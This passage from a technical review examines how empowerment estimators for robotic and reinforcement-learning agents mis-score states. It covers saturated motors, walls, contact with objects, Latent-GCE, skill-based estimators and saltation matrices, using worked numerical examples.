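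This probably did not affect the swing-up run that Salge and colleagues plotted, where empowerment never exceeded 0.33 bits. In a single channel with a signal this weak, replacing the mean-square limit with a hard limit of the same size lowers the capacity by about 0.01 bits or less.

### A stronger response with a smaller range

The formula can be very inaccurate when an actuator's effect levels off at different points in different states. For example, suppose a vehicle has two gears and a throttle with power limit $P = 4$. The throttle changes the vehicle's speed over the horizon, and a sensor measures the change with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5.

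- In state A, the vehicle is in low gear. Each unit of throttle changes the speed by 2, but the total change cannot exceed 1 in either direction.
- In state B, it is in high gear. Each unit of throttle changes the speed by 1, and the response is linear throughout.

For one channel with gain $g$ and noise variance $\sigma_z^2$, the formula is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+g^2P/\sigma_z^2)$. It gives

$$C_A = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{4\times4}{0.25}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2 65 \approx 3.01, \qquad C_B = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1\times4}{0.25}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2 17 \approx 2.04$$

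The value for B is exact because the channel meets all the formula's conditions. A real high gear would also have a limit, but if that limit were 10 units of throttle, five standard deviations from the mean, fewer than one in a million Gaussian probing actions would reach it.

The value for A is far too high. Like the height of the mark on the turning wheel, the change in speed stays between $-1$ and $1$, so its mean square cannot exceed 1. The true capacity is therefore at most

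$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{0.25}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2 5 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The peak-limited bound is lower still. The largest effect is two standard deviations of the noise, so $\alpha = 2$, the effective number of outcomes is 1.97 and the capacity is at most 0.98 bits. At this $\alpha$, the best input produces only the speed changes $-1$, 0 and 1. A numerical search over their probabilities gives a capacity of 0.94 bits, which the agent reaches by leaving the throttle at zero about one time in seven and otherwise choosing the two extremes equally often.

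The formula thus puts A almost 1 bit above B, when A is actually 1.1 bits below. We can also see more simply that A's capacity cannot be higher, because every change in speed that is possible in A is also possible in B, with at most one unit of throttle and the same noise.

### A motor that is already at its limit

Saturation can also make the formula give an estimate of zero when the agent has plenty of influence. Suppose that in state C an underwater vehicle holds its position against a current. Each unit of command adds one unit of thrust, up to a maximum of 1 in either direction, and the nominal command is 1.5, so the thruster is already at its maximum. The sensor measures the thrust with the same noise as before, and $P = 4$ now limits the deviation from the nominal command.

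A slightly stronger or weaker command doesn't change the thrust, so the derivative is zero, and so is the formula's result at every power limit. But the agent can turn the thrust off by lowering the command by 1.5, or put the thruster into full reverse by lowering it by 2.5. Together with the nominal command, these give the agent the same three outcomes as in state A. Choosing among them with the probabilities that maximize capacity requires a mean squared deviation of about 3, which is within the limit. States A and C therefore have the same true capacity of 0.94 bits, but the formula gives 3.01 bits for A and 0 for C.

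If the nominal command is exactly 1, the response has a slope of 1 below that point and 0 above it. The derivative does not exist there, so the score depends on how the program estimates it. A program that compares a small step up with a small step down would use a slope of 0.5, which is half the true slope for reducing the command.

This problem does not arise when the nominal actions are zero and the motor is idle. But *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* optimizes the nominal actions, and an underpowered machine often performs best with its motor at full power. Each saturated step puts a column of zeros in the channel matrix, so the formula underestimates the empowerment of states from which the nominal trajectory saturates the motor.

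### What the remedies cost

The table compares three calculations with the true capacity, in bits, at $P = 4$. State B has no peak limit, so its value stays the same.

| Calculation | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with the derivative | 3.01 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Formula with a fitted slope | 0.90 | 2.04 | 0.63 |
| Peak-limited upper bound | 0.98 | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| True capacity | 0.94 | 2.04 | 0.94 |

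The simplest remedy is to lower the power limit until the probing actions rarely saturate the motor. At $P = 1/16$, a typical throttle setting in state A is 0.25, half the setting at which the response levels off. The formula gives 0.50 bits for A, whose true capacity is at least 0.49, and 0.16 bits for B, which is exact. Both scores are now accurate, but they rank A above B, which is correct for an agent with $P = 1/16$ and wrong for one with $P = 4$. The true order reverses near $P = 0.67$, while the formula ranks A higher at every power limit. Lowering $P$ does not help in state C either, because the derivative there remains zero.

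Another remedy is to replace the derivative with a slope fitted to sampled actions and outcomes. If the samples are Gaussian with a mean square of 4, the slope is 0.39 in A and 0.30 in C, and both states correctly rank below B. The method still gives A and C different scores, although their true capacities are equal. It needs many simulated trials for each state, and the result depends on how the researcher chooses the samples. Throttle settings spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$ give a slope of 0.73 in state A and a score of 1.63 bits, well above the true capacity. The slope is also valid only for the power limit at which it was fitted. With a slope of 0.39, the score for A at $P = 1/16$ would be 0.03 bits, which would wrongly put it below B.

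The peak-limited bound comes closest to the true values here, but it requires knowing where the effect levels off in each state. Because it is only an upper bound, it also cannot determine which of two saturating states has higher empowerment when their scores are very close.

Sequences of several actions are harder to handle. *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support* (2025) notes that researchers have extended Smith's result to channels with several dimensions, but separate limits on each action do not become separate limits on each independent channel. For two pushes, the allowed sequences form a square. The singular value decomposition turns the axes, so how far the agent can go along one channel depends on what it does along the other. Bounding each channel by its largest possible input and adding the results still gives an upper bound, but it may be too loose. For the cart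 with singular values of 2 and 1, limiting each push to $\sqrt{1/2}$ gives a total of 1.40 bits, while water-filling at $P = 1$ gives a tighter upper bound of 1.17 bits for the same pushes. The peak-limited bound is tighter for stronger pushes. With a limit of 5 on each push, it gives 4.99 bits, compared with 5.68 from water-filling at $P = 50$.

When only a few important comparisons are needed, the slower sampling method of Jung and colleagues avoids these problems, because its list of torques can stay within the motor's limit and its simulations can include the saturation. Smith's result implies that even a short list may lose no capacity. In state A, full throttle in each direction and zero torque are enough to reach the full capacity of 0.94 bits.

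### Thrust-limited vehicles

Thrusters are a natural test for these methods. *Computation of Empowerment for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Catenacci Volpi, De Palma and colleagues, 2016) calculates empowerment for a simplified model of the eFolaga, a small autonomous underwater vehicle, moving in a vertical plane. It proposes empowerment as a built-in cost function that the vehicle could compute during a mission.

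The study was part of WiMUST, a European project to survey the seabed with a fleet of underwater vehicles towing hydrophones. Indiveri, Antonelli and colleagues describe the project in *Overview and first year progress of the Widely scalable Mobile Underwater Sonar* and call it the first use of empowerment in marine robotics. They wanted the mission planner to monitor each vehicle's empowerment, because a low value could be a sign that the vehicle had got stuck or crashed, or was about to.

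Neither the abstract of the 2016 study nor the project overview specifies how the calculation treats the maximum thrust. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, a later paper by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, mentions balancing a marine vehicle upright as a case where maximizing empowerment coincides with a natural goal. Its experiments use discrete actions in grid worlds, where saturation does not arise.

A warning system that used the linear-Gaussian formula could give a score of zero to a vehicle at full thrust against a current, just as it would to one trapped in a net. The planner could tell them apart by repeating the calculation with a lower nominal thrust, which would raise the first vehicle's score but not the second's. The system could also miss a real loss of thrust, which is harder to notice. If weed fouled a thruster so that it responded normally to small commands but reached its maximum much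 earlier, the derivative at zero thrust would not change, and the vehicle would keep its normal score.

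## Walls, and channel matrices fitted to data

A wall limits an agent much as a saturated motor does, because beyond a certain point a stronger push changes nothing. But a wall's effect on empowerment also depends on where the agent starts. The standard test is a ball that the agent can push inside a box. The agent can send the ball in any direction from the middle, but half of the pushes have no effect when the ball is next to a wall, so empowerment should be highest at the centre.

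*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a general result of this kind: states with high empowerment lie at the centre of a large range of reachable futures, though the distance between two futures measures information rather than length.

### Tangent and fitted slopes near a wall

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong with a tangent channel matrix. Suppose the ball rests at a distance $d$ from a wall on its left. A push $a$ moves it by $a$ unless the wall stops it first, so its displacement is $\max(-d, a)$. The sensor noise has variance 1, and the power limit is $P = 12$.

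A ball at rest stays where it is without a push. However close the wall is, a small enough push does not move the ball far enough to hit it, so the derivative is 1 and the tangent score is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+12) \approx 1.85$ bits. The score is therefore the same everywhere in the box, even a millimetre from the wall. If the ball is already rolling and would come to rest against the wall without a push, the derivative is zero, and so is the score.

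The tangent method in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* has the same limitation. In a walled arena, it would not detect a wall unless the agents were already going to hit it or the simulator smoothed its contact forces so that they began before contact.

A fitted channel matrix avoids this because some of the sampled pushes do reach the wall. If a program draws pushes evenly from $-6$ to 6, their mean square is 12, which matches the power limit. The least-squares slope is then

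$$b(d) = \frac{E[a\,\max(-d,a)]}{E[a^2]} = \frac12 + \frac{d}{8} - \frac{d^3}{864} \qquad (0 \le d \le 6)$$

Six or more units from the wall, the fitted slope is 1 and the score is 1.85 bits. At 3 units, the slope is 0.84 and the score is 1.63. At the wall, the slope is ½ and the score is 1.00. In a two-dimensional box with twice the power limit, the fitted scores are 3.70 bits in the middle, 2.86 beside a wall and 2.00 in a corner. The tangent score is 3.70 in all three places.

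The wall affects the fitted score only where the largest sampled push can reach it. With pushes between $-1$ and 1, the score would be constant at positions more than one unit from the wall.

The fitted score at the wall is too low. An agent there gains nothing by pushing into the wall, so it should only push away from it. If the sizes of those pushes follow a half-Gaussian distribution with a mean square of 12, the agent gets 1.14 bits, so the true capacity is at least that. The true capacity is still below the 1.85 bits in the open, because every outcome available at the wall is also available in the open with a push no larger. The fitted slope therefore ranks the two states correctly.

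The linear fit does less well if the wall reflects the ball elastically. At the wall, pushes of $-3$ and $3$ both leave the ball 3 units away, so the best straight line through the outcomes is level and the fitted score is zero. The true capacity has not changed, since the agent can still choose pushes away from the wall. A ball in thick mud that moves a quarter as far as normal would score 0.40 bits, its exact capacity, and would wrongly rank above the ball beside the reflecting wall.

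### Estimating the noise as well

The fitted slope above assumes that the noise level is known and is the same everywhere. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani estimated both the channel matrix and the noise from samples. For each starting state, their program simulates many action sequences and computes the covariances between all the actions and all the final sensor values. With $K_{AA}$ for the covariance of the actions, $K_{SS}$ for that of the sensor values, and $K_{SA}$ and $K_{AS}$ for the covariances between the two, the standard formulas are

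$$\hat T = K_{SA}K_{AA}^{-1}, \qquad \hat\Sigma_z = K_{SS} - K_{SA}K_{AA}^{-1}K_{AS}$$

The first is the fitted channel matrix, and the second is the variation in the outcome that the matrix leaves unexplained. The program treats this remainder as Gaussian noise, rescales it to be equal in all directions and applies water-filling. The formulas printed in the paper swap some of the action and sensor blocks. Because the paper's experiments have four actions and four sensor values, a program that followed them would run without an error message.

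The purpose was to handle other agents, whose behaviour adds noise in some places but not in others. Two round agents, each with a radius of 15 cm, move on a plane. At each step, an agent turns by up to 45 degrees and accelerates in its new direction. The program tries five turns at each of four steps, which gives 625 sequences, and simulates each sequence ten times. The second agent moves at random, moves straight ahead or stays still.

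The first agent's empowerment falls most where it might collide with an agent that moves at random, and much less where the other agent is predictable or fixed. Accordingly, only three of a greedy controller's plotted paths collide with the random agent, while most collide with the one that moves straight ahead. Salge and his co-authors note that this depends on the physics they chose, in which collisions do no damage; the agent would avoid them all if they broke its motors.

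The method cannot distinguish randomness from curvature. In the one-dimensional box with the wall that stops the ball, the fitted straight line leaves a variance of 0.75 unexplained, although the wall is perfectly predictable. Adding this variance to the sensor noise gives a score of 0.72 bits. The table compares the methods' scores, in bits, for a ball resting far from a wall and for one almost touching it.

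| State | Tangent slope | Fitted slope, known noise | Covariance method | True capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the wall | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Beside a wall that stops the ball | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.72 | at least 1.14 |
| Beside a wall that reflects it | 1.85 | 0 | 0 | at least 1.14 |

In the experiment with two agents, repeating an action sequence gives the same result every time when the second agent is fixed or predictable, and the paper mentions no sensor noise. All the noise in the fitted channel would then come from curvature in the relationship between actions and outcomes, so the score measures how close to linear that relationship is. Part of the small dip near the fixed agent may come from collisions making the relationship less linear, rather than from a loss of options. The much larger dip near the random agent reflects real uncertainty.

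Even there, the method uses one noise level for all the actions available from a state. If an agent can steer towards or away from the random one, some of its actions have uncertain results and others have reliable results. It could favour the reliable actions, so its true capacity may be higher than the score.

Counting curvature as noise gives one guarantee that the tangent score lacks. If the sampled actions are Gaussian and use the full power limit, the score for a single channel can never exceed the true capacity, apart from sampling error.

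### Latent-GCE: learning the matrix with neural networks

Running thousands of simulations for each state is slow, and a robot may have only camera images instead of positions and velocities. Zhao and colleagues addressed both problems with Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, or Latent-GCE (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2021). A neural network learns to predict the channel matrix for any starting state, so experience gathered in one state helps estimate the matrix in similar ones.

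Zhao and colleagues train the system in a loop:

1. The agent follows its current policy and records the starting state, the next $H$ actions and the state after them.
2. One network, the state encoder, turns each state or image into a list of numbers $z$, called its latent coordinates. A second encoder does the same for the whole action sequence and produces $b$.
3. A third network takes $z$ and outputs all the entries of the channel matrix $T(z)$.
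4. Multiplying the matrix by the latent actions gives a prediction of the latent final state, $T(z)\,b$. Training adjusts the networks to make this prediction accurate.
5. A singular value decomposition and water-filling turn $T(z)$ into a capacity.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses that capacity as the reward for being in the state, updates the policy, and the loop starts again.

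The encoders could make prediction trivially easy by mapping every state to the same point. To prevent this, each has a matching decoder that must recover the original from the latent coordinates. With $\hat s$ and $\hat A$ for the decoded state and actions and $z'$ for the latent final state, the training loss is

$$L = E\lVert \hat s - s\rVert^2 + E\lVert \hat A - A\rVert^2 + E\lVert T(z)\,b - z'\rVert^2$$

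As in the tangent method, the model is linear in the latent actions but not in the starting state. For tasks where the agent observes its state directly, such as the box and the ordinary pendulum, Zhao and colleagues use the raw states and actions without encoders. They use learned encoders for the pendulum observed through images and for a hopping robot.

### Results on five tasks

The main competitors in 2021 were variational estimators, which train a network to guess which actions led from one state to another. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had distinguishable effects, and the average score of the guesses gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with two of these estimators, VIM (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) and the method from *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*. For the landscapes, they added two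 methods that learn a set of distinct skills.

In the box, every method found the region of high empowerment in the middle, and Latent-GCE and both variational methods trained a policy that kept the ball there. This result matters most for comparing tangent and fitted matrices, because a tangent matrix would have given a flat empowerment landscape.

On the pendulum, only Latent-GCE consistently learned to balance at the top. The newer variational method produced a similar but less smooth empowerment landscape. Latent-GCE's estimates also varied less across ten training runs and settled sooner. The empowerment landscape converged after about 200,000 simulation steps and the policy after about a million.

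In the third task, the agent saw the pendulum only as pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images. It needed pairs because a single image does not show how fast the pendulum is moving. When the pendulum started upright, the networks correctly predicted the final image for each plotted action sequence. The policy also swung the pendulum up from the bottom. VIM did not assign a high score to the upright position.

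On the cart with a hinged pole, Latent-GCE was compared with training on two ordinary rewards. One fell with the square of the pole's angle from upright, and the other was given only when the pole was within 18 degrees of upright. Latent-GCE learned about as fast as training on the first reward and performed about as well in the end, without a reward defined in terms of the angle.

In the last task, a thick wall with two tunnels divides a box of 20 by 20 units in half, and the agent, a ball of radius 1, has to reach a goal on the other side. The tunnel in the middle is narrow, and the wider one is further from the goal. The agent can move up to half a unit in each direction per step, so it cannot get from the middle of a 10-unit tunnel to either end within the five-step horizon. Empowerment was low in the tunnels and the corners. When the reward combined reaching the goal with a bonus for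 empowerment, a larger bonus made the agent more likely to take the longer route.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the wide tunnel as the safer choice, but nothing in this environment can hurt the agent, because a collision only moves it back to the surface of the wall. The experiment shows that the learned scores are good enough to change a route, but it does not test whether low empowerment indicates danger.

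### What the pendulum comparison can show

The paper's evidence that the estimator converges to the true landscape comes mostly from the pendulum. The "ground truth" there is itself a linearized formula, so comparing the estimate with it cannot reveal linearization errors. The formula also covers only three simple time steps, so the match could hide errors from the time-stepping rule too. For the box, where linearization fails near the walls, the paper has no calculated reference and relies on the expected shape.

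An independent repetition has the same limitation. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Latent-GCE and recovered the peaks at the centre of the box and the top of the pendulum. Their reference for the pendulum was again a linearized model, and they trained each landscape only once. Their version of VIM failed on both tasks, although VIM had succeeded in the original box experiment, so the results of such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers implement the competing method.

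Running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm at a few positions in the one-dimensional box would be a more demanding test, because the errors there are large and easy to calculate.

The printed loss also lacks a constant term, as does the 625-sample regression on the pendulum. The omission matters here because the data come from the policy, and a trained policy pushes in a preferred direction.

Suppose the ball is in the open, 10 units from the centre of the box, and the origin is at the centre. If the policy's pushes average 1 towards the centre, with a variance of 12, the fitted slope is 0.23 instead of 1, and the score at $P = 12$ is 0.36 bits instead of 1.85. If the pushes average 1 away from the centre, the score is 2.63 bits. A policy that already prefers the centre would therefore make the centre look more empowered even in a box without walls. Predicting the change in position instead of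 the position itself would remove the error, and Zhao and colleagues' program may have done this.

### Whose units are the bits in?

Latent-GCE adds noise to the latent state and limits the power of the latent actions. The noise level and the power limit are therefore defined in coordinates that the encoders learn during training, rather than in physical units, as a sensor's noise and a motor's power would be.

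The loss does not fix the scale of these coordinates. If the action encoder doubled its outputs, the decoder could halve them and the channel matrix could shrink by half, leaving all three terms of the loss unchanged. The singular values would then be half as large, which has the same effect on the capacity as dividing the power limit by four.

Such a change can reverse a ranking. In the three-step pendulum example, the hanging position ranks above the upright one at $P = 4$ and below it at $P = 1$. Two training runs with the same loss and the same nominal power limit could thus produce opposite rankings of the two positions.

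The state encoder can also use different scales in different parts of the state space. If it spreads out the images from one region, actions there have larger effects in latent coordinates, and the score rises without any change in what the agent can do. A learned action encoder can supply the missing constant by making one latent coordinate the same for all action sequences, but water-filling would then treat that coordinate as something the agent can vary and allocate power to it.

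None of this affects the tasks without learned encoders. In the image task, the close match with the tangent landscape suggests that the encoders' scales happened to be reasonable. Ji and colleagues added a loss on the size of the latent coordinates, which discourages extreme scales but still does not tie the noise to a real sensor. One could tie it to a sensor by decoding the predicted states and adding the noise to the decoded output, but the channel would then no longer be linear.

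### The case against variational bounds

Zhao and colleagues prefer a Gaussian channel to a variational bound because variational estimators need a lot of data, are often unstable in training and may be biased. Variational estimators also require training three sets of networks at the same time: the policy, a source that generates probing actions, and a decoder that predicts them. Latent-GCE requires training only the policy and the channel model, because water-filling finds the best probing distribution directly.

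*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a variational method can underestimate empowerment in two ways. The decoder may infer actions less accurately than the evidence allows, or the probing actions may be worse than the best possible ones. Both errors can vary in size from state to state and distort the ranking of states by empowerment. Water-filling removes the second error if the channel is linear and Gaussian.

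Zhao and colleagues also call their estimator unbiased, but this is true only under the same condition. The condition fails near a wall, where the fitted score can be more than one bit too low however much data the agent collects. A variational method can in principle handle a reflecting wall, because the decoder can learn that a ball 3 units away came from a push of 3, and the source can learn to avoid pushes into the wall. Its errors come from imperfect training rather than from the form of the model, so more data and better networks can reduce them.

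Coverage is a problem for Latent-GCE as well. As its policy converges, the agent tries a narrower range of actions, and the fitted matrix becomes more like a tangent matrix. Walls that the agent no longer hits would then disappear from the empowerment landscape.

### Estimators without a linear channel

Recent methods have mostly abandoned the linear channel. The simplest replacement is the entropy formula from *C-STEP*. For the one-dimensional box with $P = 12$, it gives the open position exactly 1 bit more empowerment than the position at the wall. With a noise variance of 1, the true gap is at most 0.71 bits, but the formula ranks the two positions correctly whether or not the wall reflects the ball.

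Other methods measure empowerment with skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a policy, selected by an index or a vector, that reacts to what happens. A state has high empowerment if an observer can tell from a later state which skill the agent is using. *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) learns the skills and a representation of the observations together, using a tighter variational bound than earlier work.

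Ji and colleagues turn this idea into a controller called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". In each episode, one policy first moves the agent for 100 steps. The agent then picks a skill at random and follows it for 300 steps, while a classifier learns to recognize skills from their outcomes. The classifier's success gives the estimate of empowerment at the point where the skill began, and the first policy learns to reach points where the estimate is high. Walls need no special treatment because the skills run into them in the simulation.

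The closest equivalent to the box is a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a walled arena. The ant starts in a corner and, with SEE, learns to walk to the central region and stay there. With Latent-GCE and VIM, it barely moves. When the empowerment estimate counts only the position of a ball in the arena, the ant walks to the ball with SEE. With Latent-GCE, it does so inconsistently and sometimes kicks the ball into the corner, where empowerment should be low.

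This comparison is weaker evidence against Latent-GCE than it looks. The public code does not include the version with learned encoders, so Ji and colleagues had to reconstruct it. Their version had to compress sequences of 100 actions into 32 latent coordinates. The paper suggests that the failure came from poor coverage of the possible action sequences, but the linear channel or the compression could also explain it. SEE also needed 500 million simulation steps for each training run on the ant.

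*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recorded data alone. The method learns 50 skills and the distribution of states each would visit from any starting point. It learns these distributions recursively, treating the future from one state as that state plus the future from the next. The recordings therefore don't have to come from the skills themselves. In a maze, the estimate peaks at the two corridor junctions and falls in dead ends and corners. It drops sharply at teleporters that send the agent to a random place. Four older estimators, adapted to the same data, gave noisy, saturated or otherwise unusable maps.

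The new estimators still need noise. Garg and colleagues point out that without it, a state would score nearly the maximum (5.6 bits with 50 skills) whenever the skills' paths share no states, even if those paths are close together. They add a small random disturbance to the actions. Ji and colleagues blur the classifier's input states, because otherwise it can identify skills that hardly change anything. In both cases, the researcher's choice of noise determines which differences count, as the choice of noise variance does in the linear-Gaussian formula.

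These papers also do not show that the rankings are correct. Garg and colleagues check their maps only by eye, because the true empowerment of these environments is unavailable. Ji and colleagues use external measures, such as the distance to the centre of the arena. Their estimate is a lower bound only under ideal training, and even a valid bound can put two states in the wrong order if it is tighter for one than for the other. *The Geometry of Empowerment* adds that in continuous systems a state may have unlimited empowerment and still offer almost no advantage for later tasks, so even a perfect estimator could lead an agent to such a state.

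## Pushing an object that is not yet in contact

A tangent channel matrix underestimates an agent's options when the agent could push an object it has not yet touched, because the matrix leaves out the new options that contact would create. Near a wall, it can instead overestimate the agent's options by leaving out the wall's restrictions.

At the end of their 2012 paper, Salge and colleagues warned that collisions could make the linearization error "uncontrollably large". They noted that the slower methods gave intuitive results in such cases, but left open how well the linear-Gaussian approximation would work.

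The problem is easiest to see when the sensor measures only the object. If the sensor also measured the agent's position, the empowerment estimate would be high just because the agent can move, and it would be harder to notice that the object contributes nothing.

### A block one unit away

Suppose an agent stands at a distance $d$ from a block and moves forward by $u$. The agent pushes the block once it reaches it, so the block moves by $\max(0, u-d)$. The sensor measures this displacement with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, and the power limit is $P = 4.5$. The nominal action is to stand still.

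At a gap of 1, a slightly larger or smaller movement does not touch the block. The derivative is zero, so the tangent score is 0 bits. But the agent could stand still half the time and move by 3 the other half. The mean square of these movements is $9/2 = 4.5$, which equals the power limit, and the two outcomes are 2 units apart, or eight standard deviations of the noise. An observer can tell them apart almost every time, so this choice alone conveys about 1 bit. An agent that also uses movements of 2, 4 and more, with suitable probabilities, can convey at least 1.6 bits.

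Now compare a state in which the agent has a permanent but very weak grip on the block, which moves it by only $0.1u$. This channel is linear, so the formula is exact:

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{0.1^2\times4.5}{0.25^2}\right) = \tfrac12\log_2 1.72 \approx 0.39 \text{ bits}$$

The formula ranks the weak grip above the gap, but the true order is the reverse. An agent that followed these scores would keep holding an object it could hardly move instead of letting go and standing in front of one it could push freely.

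The order is still wrong at a lower power limit. At $P = 0.045$, an agent at a gap of 1 can move by 3 only one time in 200, but that still conveys 0.045 bits, compared with 0.005 for the weak grip. Moving the block further away does not quickly correct the order either. At a gap of 5 and the original power limit, the agent can move by 7 about one time in eleven and convey 0.44 bits.

A real arm has a maximum reach, which rules out the largest of these movements. If no movement can exceed 2.12, the square root of $P$, choosing between 0 and 2.12 conveys 0.95 bits at a gap of 1. At a gap of 3, the agent cannot reach the block, so its true empowerment over the block is zero. The tangent score is zero at both gaps, so it cannot be used to tell whether the block is within reach.

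When the gap is zero, the derivative depends on the direction, as it does for a motor exactly at its limit. The slope is 1 for moving forward, which gives a score of 3.09 bits, and 0 for moving back, which gives a score of 0.

The true capacity is at least 2.1 bits at contact and falls smoothly as the gap widens, instead of jumping. If the block moves away by a small amount, the agent can still produce all the same outcomes by moving that much further, which takes slightly more power.

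### Scoring each contact mode separately

Salge and colleagues suggested that separate linear approximations might avoid the problem, but did not try them. The block suits this approach because its response consists of two straight lines, one for each contact mode.

Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) analyse almost the same system in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*. A spring-like force pulls their robot towards a commanded position, and the robot can push a free box. In contact, the box moves by $(u-d)/(1+c)$, where $c$ increases with the box's mass and decreases with the spring's stiffness. The block in the example is the limiting case of a very light box or a very stiff spring.

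A score that combines the two modes has to include both the choice of mode and the choices within each mode. Suppose the agent stands still 51% of the time and otherwise draws its movement from a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, which uses the whole power limit. The choice between moving the block and leaving it alone contributes almost exactly 1 bit. Within the contact mode, the linear-Gaussian formula gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.25/0.0625) \approx 1.16$ bits, weighted by the 49% of the time the agent uses that mode. The total is 1.56 bits, minus at most 0.07 bits for outcomes that could have come from either mode. The score with the gap is therefore well above the score with the weak grip.

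The program must not score each mode separately and keep the higher result. If it measured the power limit from the point of contact, the contact mode would give 3.09 bits however far the agent was from the block, because the calculation would leave out the power needed to reach the block.

The main difficulty is the number of modes. For a round robot beside a box, Suh and colleagues find four linear pieces in a single time step: separated, sticking, and sliding in either direction. Three steps can produce up to 64 mode sequences, and each additional contact multiplies that number. The program would also need a way to divide the power limit among these sequences, because ordinary water-filling assumes all the channels are available at once.

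### Carrying a linearization through an impact

Some nominal trajectories do include a collision. A program can then linearize the motion before and after the impact separately, but it needs a matrix to join the two linearizations. In *Saltation Matrices* (2023), Kong, Payne and colleagues explain how to calculate this matrix and why the obvious choice is wrong.

Suppose a puck slides without friction towards a resting block of the same mass, 1 unit away. The agent chooses the puck's speed, which is nominally 2 units per second. The collision is elastic, so the puck stops and the block moves off at the puck's original speed. With a horizon of one second and the nominal speed, the puck takes half a second to arrive and the block travels for the other half. At speed $v$, the block ends up $v-1$ units from where it started, so the correct slope of its final position with respect to $v$ is 1.

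The reset map is the rule that changes the state at an impact. Here it exchanges the two velocities and leaves the positions unchanged. Its Jacobian gives a slope of 0.5, because a slightly faster puck produces a slightly faster block, which then moves for half a second. The Jacobian omits the other 0.5, which arises because a faster puck also arrives earlier, so the block starts moving sooner.

The saltation matrix adds this timing effect. If neither the reset map nor the contact condition depends explicitly on time, it is

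$$\Xi = R_s + \frac{(\dot s^+ - R_s\,\dot s^-)\,h_s}{h_s\,\dot s^-}$$

Here $R_s$ is the Jacobian of the reset map, and $\dot s^-$ and $\dot s^+$ are the rates of change of the state just before and just after the impact. The function $h$ measures the distance to contact, and $h_s$ is its gradient, written as a row vector. For the puck and block, $\Xi$ exchanges the position deviations as well as the velocity deviations, which restores the slope of 1.

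In the channel matrix, $\Xi$ goes between the Jacobian for the motion before the impact and the Jacobian for the motion after it. $\Xi$ also multiplies any disturbance that enters before the impact. With a sensor noise standard deviation of 0.25 and a power limit of 0.25 on the deviation in speed, the slope of 1 gives 1.16 bits. Using only the Jacobian of the reset map would give 0.50 bits.

An impact can also reduce the range of states an agent can reach. When a ball lands on a slope without bouncing, it loses its velocity perpendicular to the surface and can then only slide. Kong and colleagues show that the saltation matrix removes the variation in perpendicular position as well, while the Jacobian of the reset map wrongly keeps it. An empowerment calculation that used this Jacobian would therefore include influence over perpendicular position that the agent no longer has.

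None of this helps an agent that stands still in front of a block. Its nominal trajectory contains no impact, so there is no place to insert a saltation matrix, and the score stays at zero. A nominal movement of 2 would bring the agent into contact, but the linear model would then treat every probing movement as if it also reached the block. With the deviations that $P = 4.5$ allows, about a third of these movements would fall short, and the model would predict that they pull the block backwards.

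The saltation matrix is valid only if nearby trajectories go through the same impacts as the nominal one. It fails for a grazing contact, because the approach speed in its denominator falls to zero, and it fails for an agent resting against the block for the same reason. When several contacts occur at once, Kong and colleagues recommend the Bouligand derivative, which combines saltation matrices for the different orders in which the contacts could happen.

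They also report that in state estimation, a Kalman filter with saltation matrices can be about as accurate as a much slower particle filter, but it cannot represent a distribution that an impact has split, with some trajectories already in contact and others not. This limitation applies to empowerment too, because probing actions around a gap produce such a split. Their survey covers uses of saltation matrices in legged robots, power circuits and models of neurons, but none in empowerment.

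### Averaging gradients over random actions

The same zero derivative occurs in motion planning. If a robot starts out not touching a box, small changes to its plan don't move the box, so the gradient doesn't direct the robot toward it. Suh and colleagues replace the derivative with its average over random perturbations, which they call a bundled gradient. Some of the perturbed movements reach the box and have a slope of 1, and the rest have a slope of 0.

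For the block and Gaussian perturbations $w$ with variance $P$, the averaged slope is the probability of reaching the block:

$$b(d) = E\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\max(0,u-d)\right]_{u=w} = \Pr(w>d)$$

At a gap of 1 this is 0.32. With Gaussian perturbations it equals the least-squares regression slope, so this repair is equivalent to using a fitted channel matrix. The table shows how the repair changes the scores, in bits, at $P = 4.5$ without a maximum reach.

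| State | Tangent slope | Averaged slope | True capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the block | 0 or 3.09 | 2.12 | at least 2.12 |
| Gap of 1 | 0 | 1.53 | at least 1.6 |
| Gap of 3 | 0 | 0.27 | at least 0.68 |
| Gap of 5 | 0 | less than 0.01 | at least 0.44 |
| Weak grip | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The averaged scores rise steadily as the agent approaches the block, so a greedy controller would have a gradient to follow. They also rank a gap of 1 above the weak grip. But the averaged slope falls too fast with distance, and beyond a gap of about 2.7 the weak grip wrongly ranks first again.

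As in the walled box, the sampled movements must be large enough to make contact. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 2.12, the score at a gap of 1 would return to zero. Suh and colleagues shrink the perturbations as their planner improves its plan, so that it ends up solving the original problem. This works for planning because the robot has usually reached the object by then. But an empowerment calculation must keep the perturbations as wide as the probing actions.

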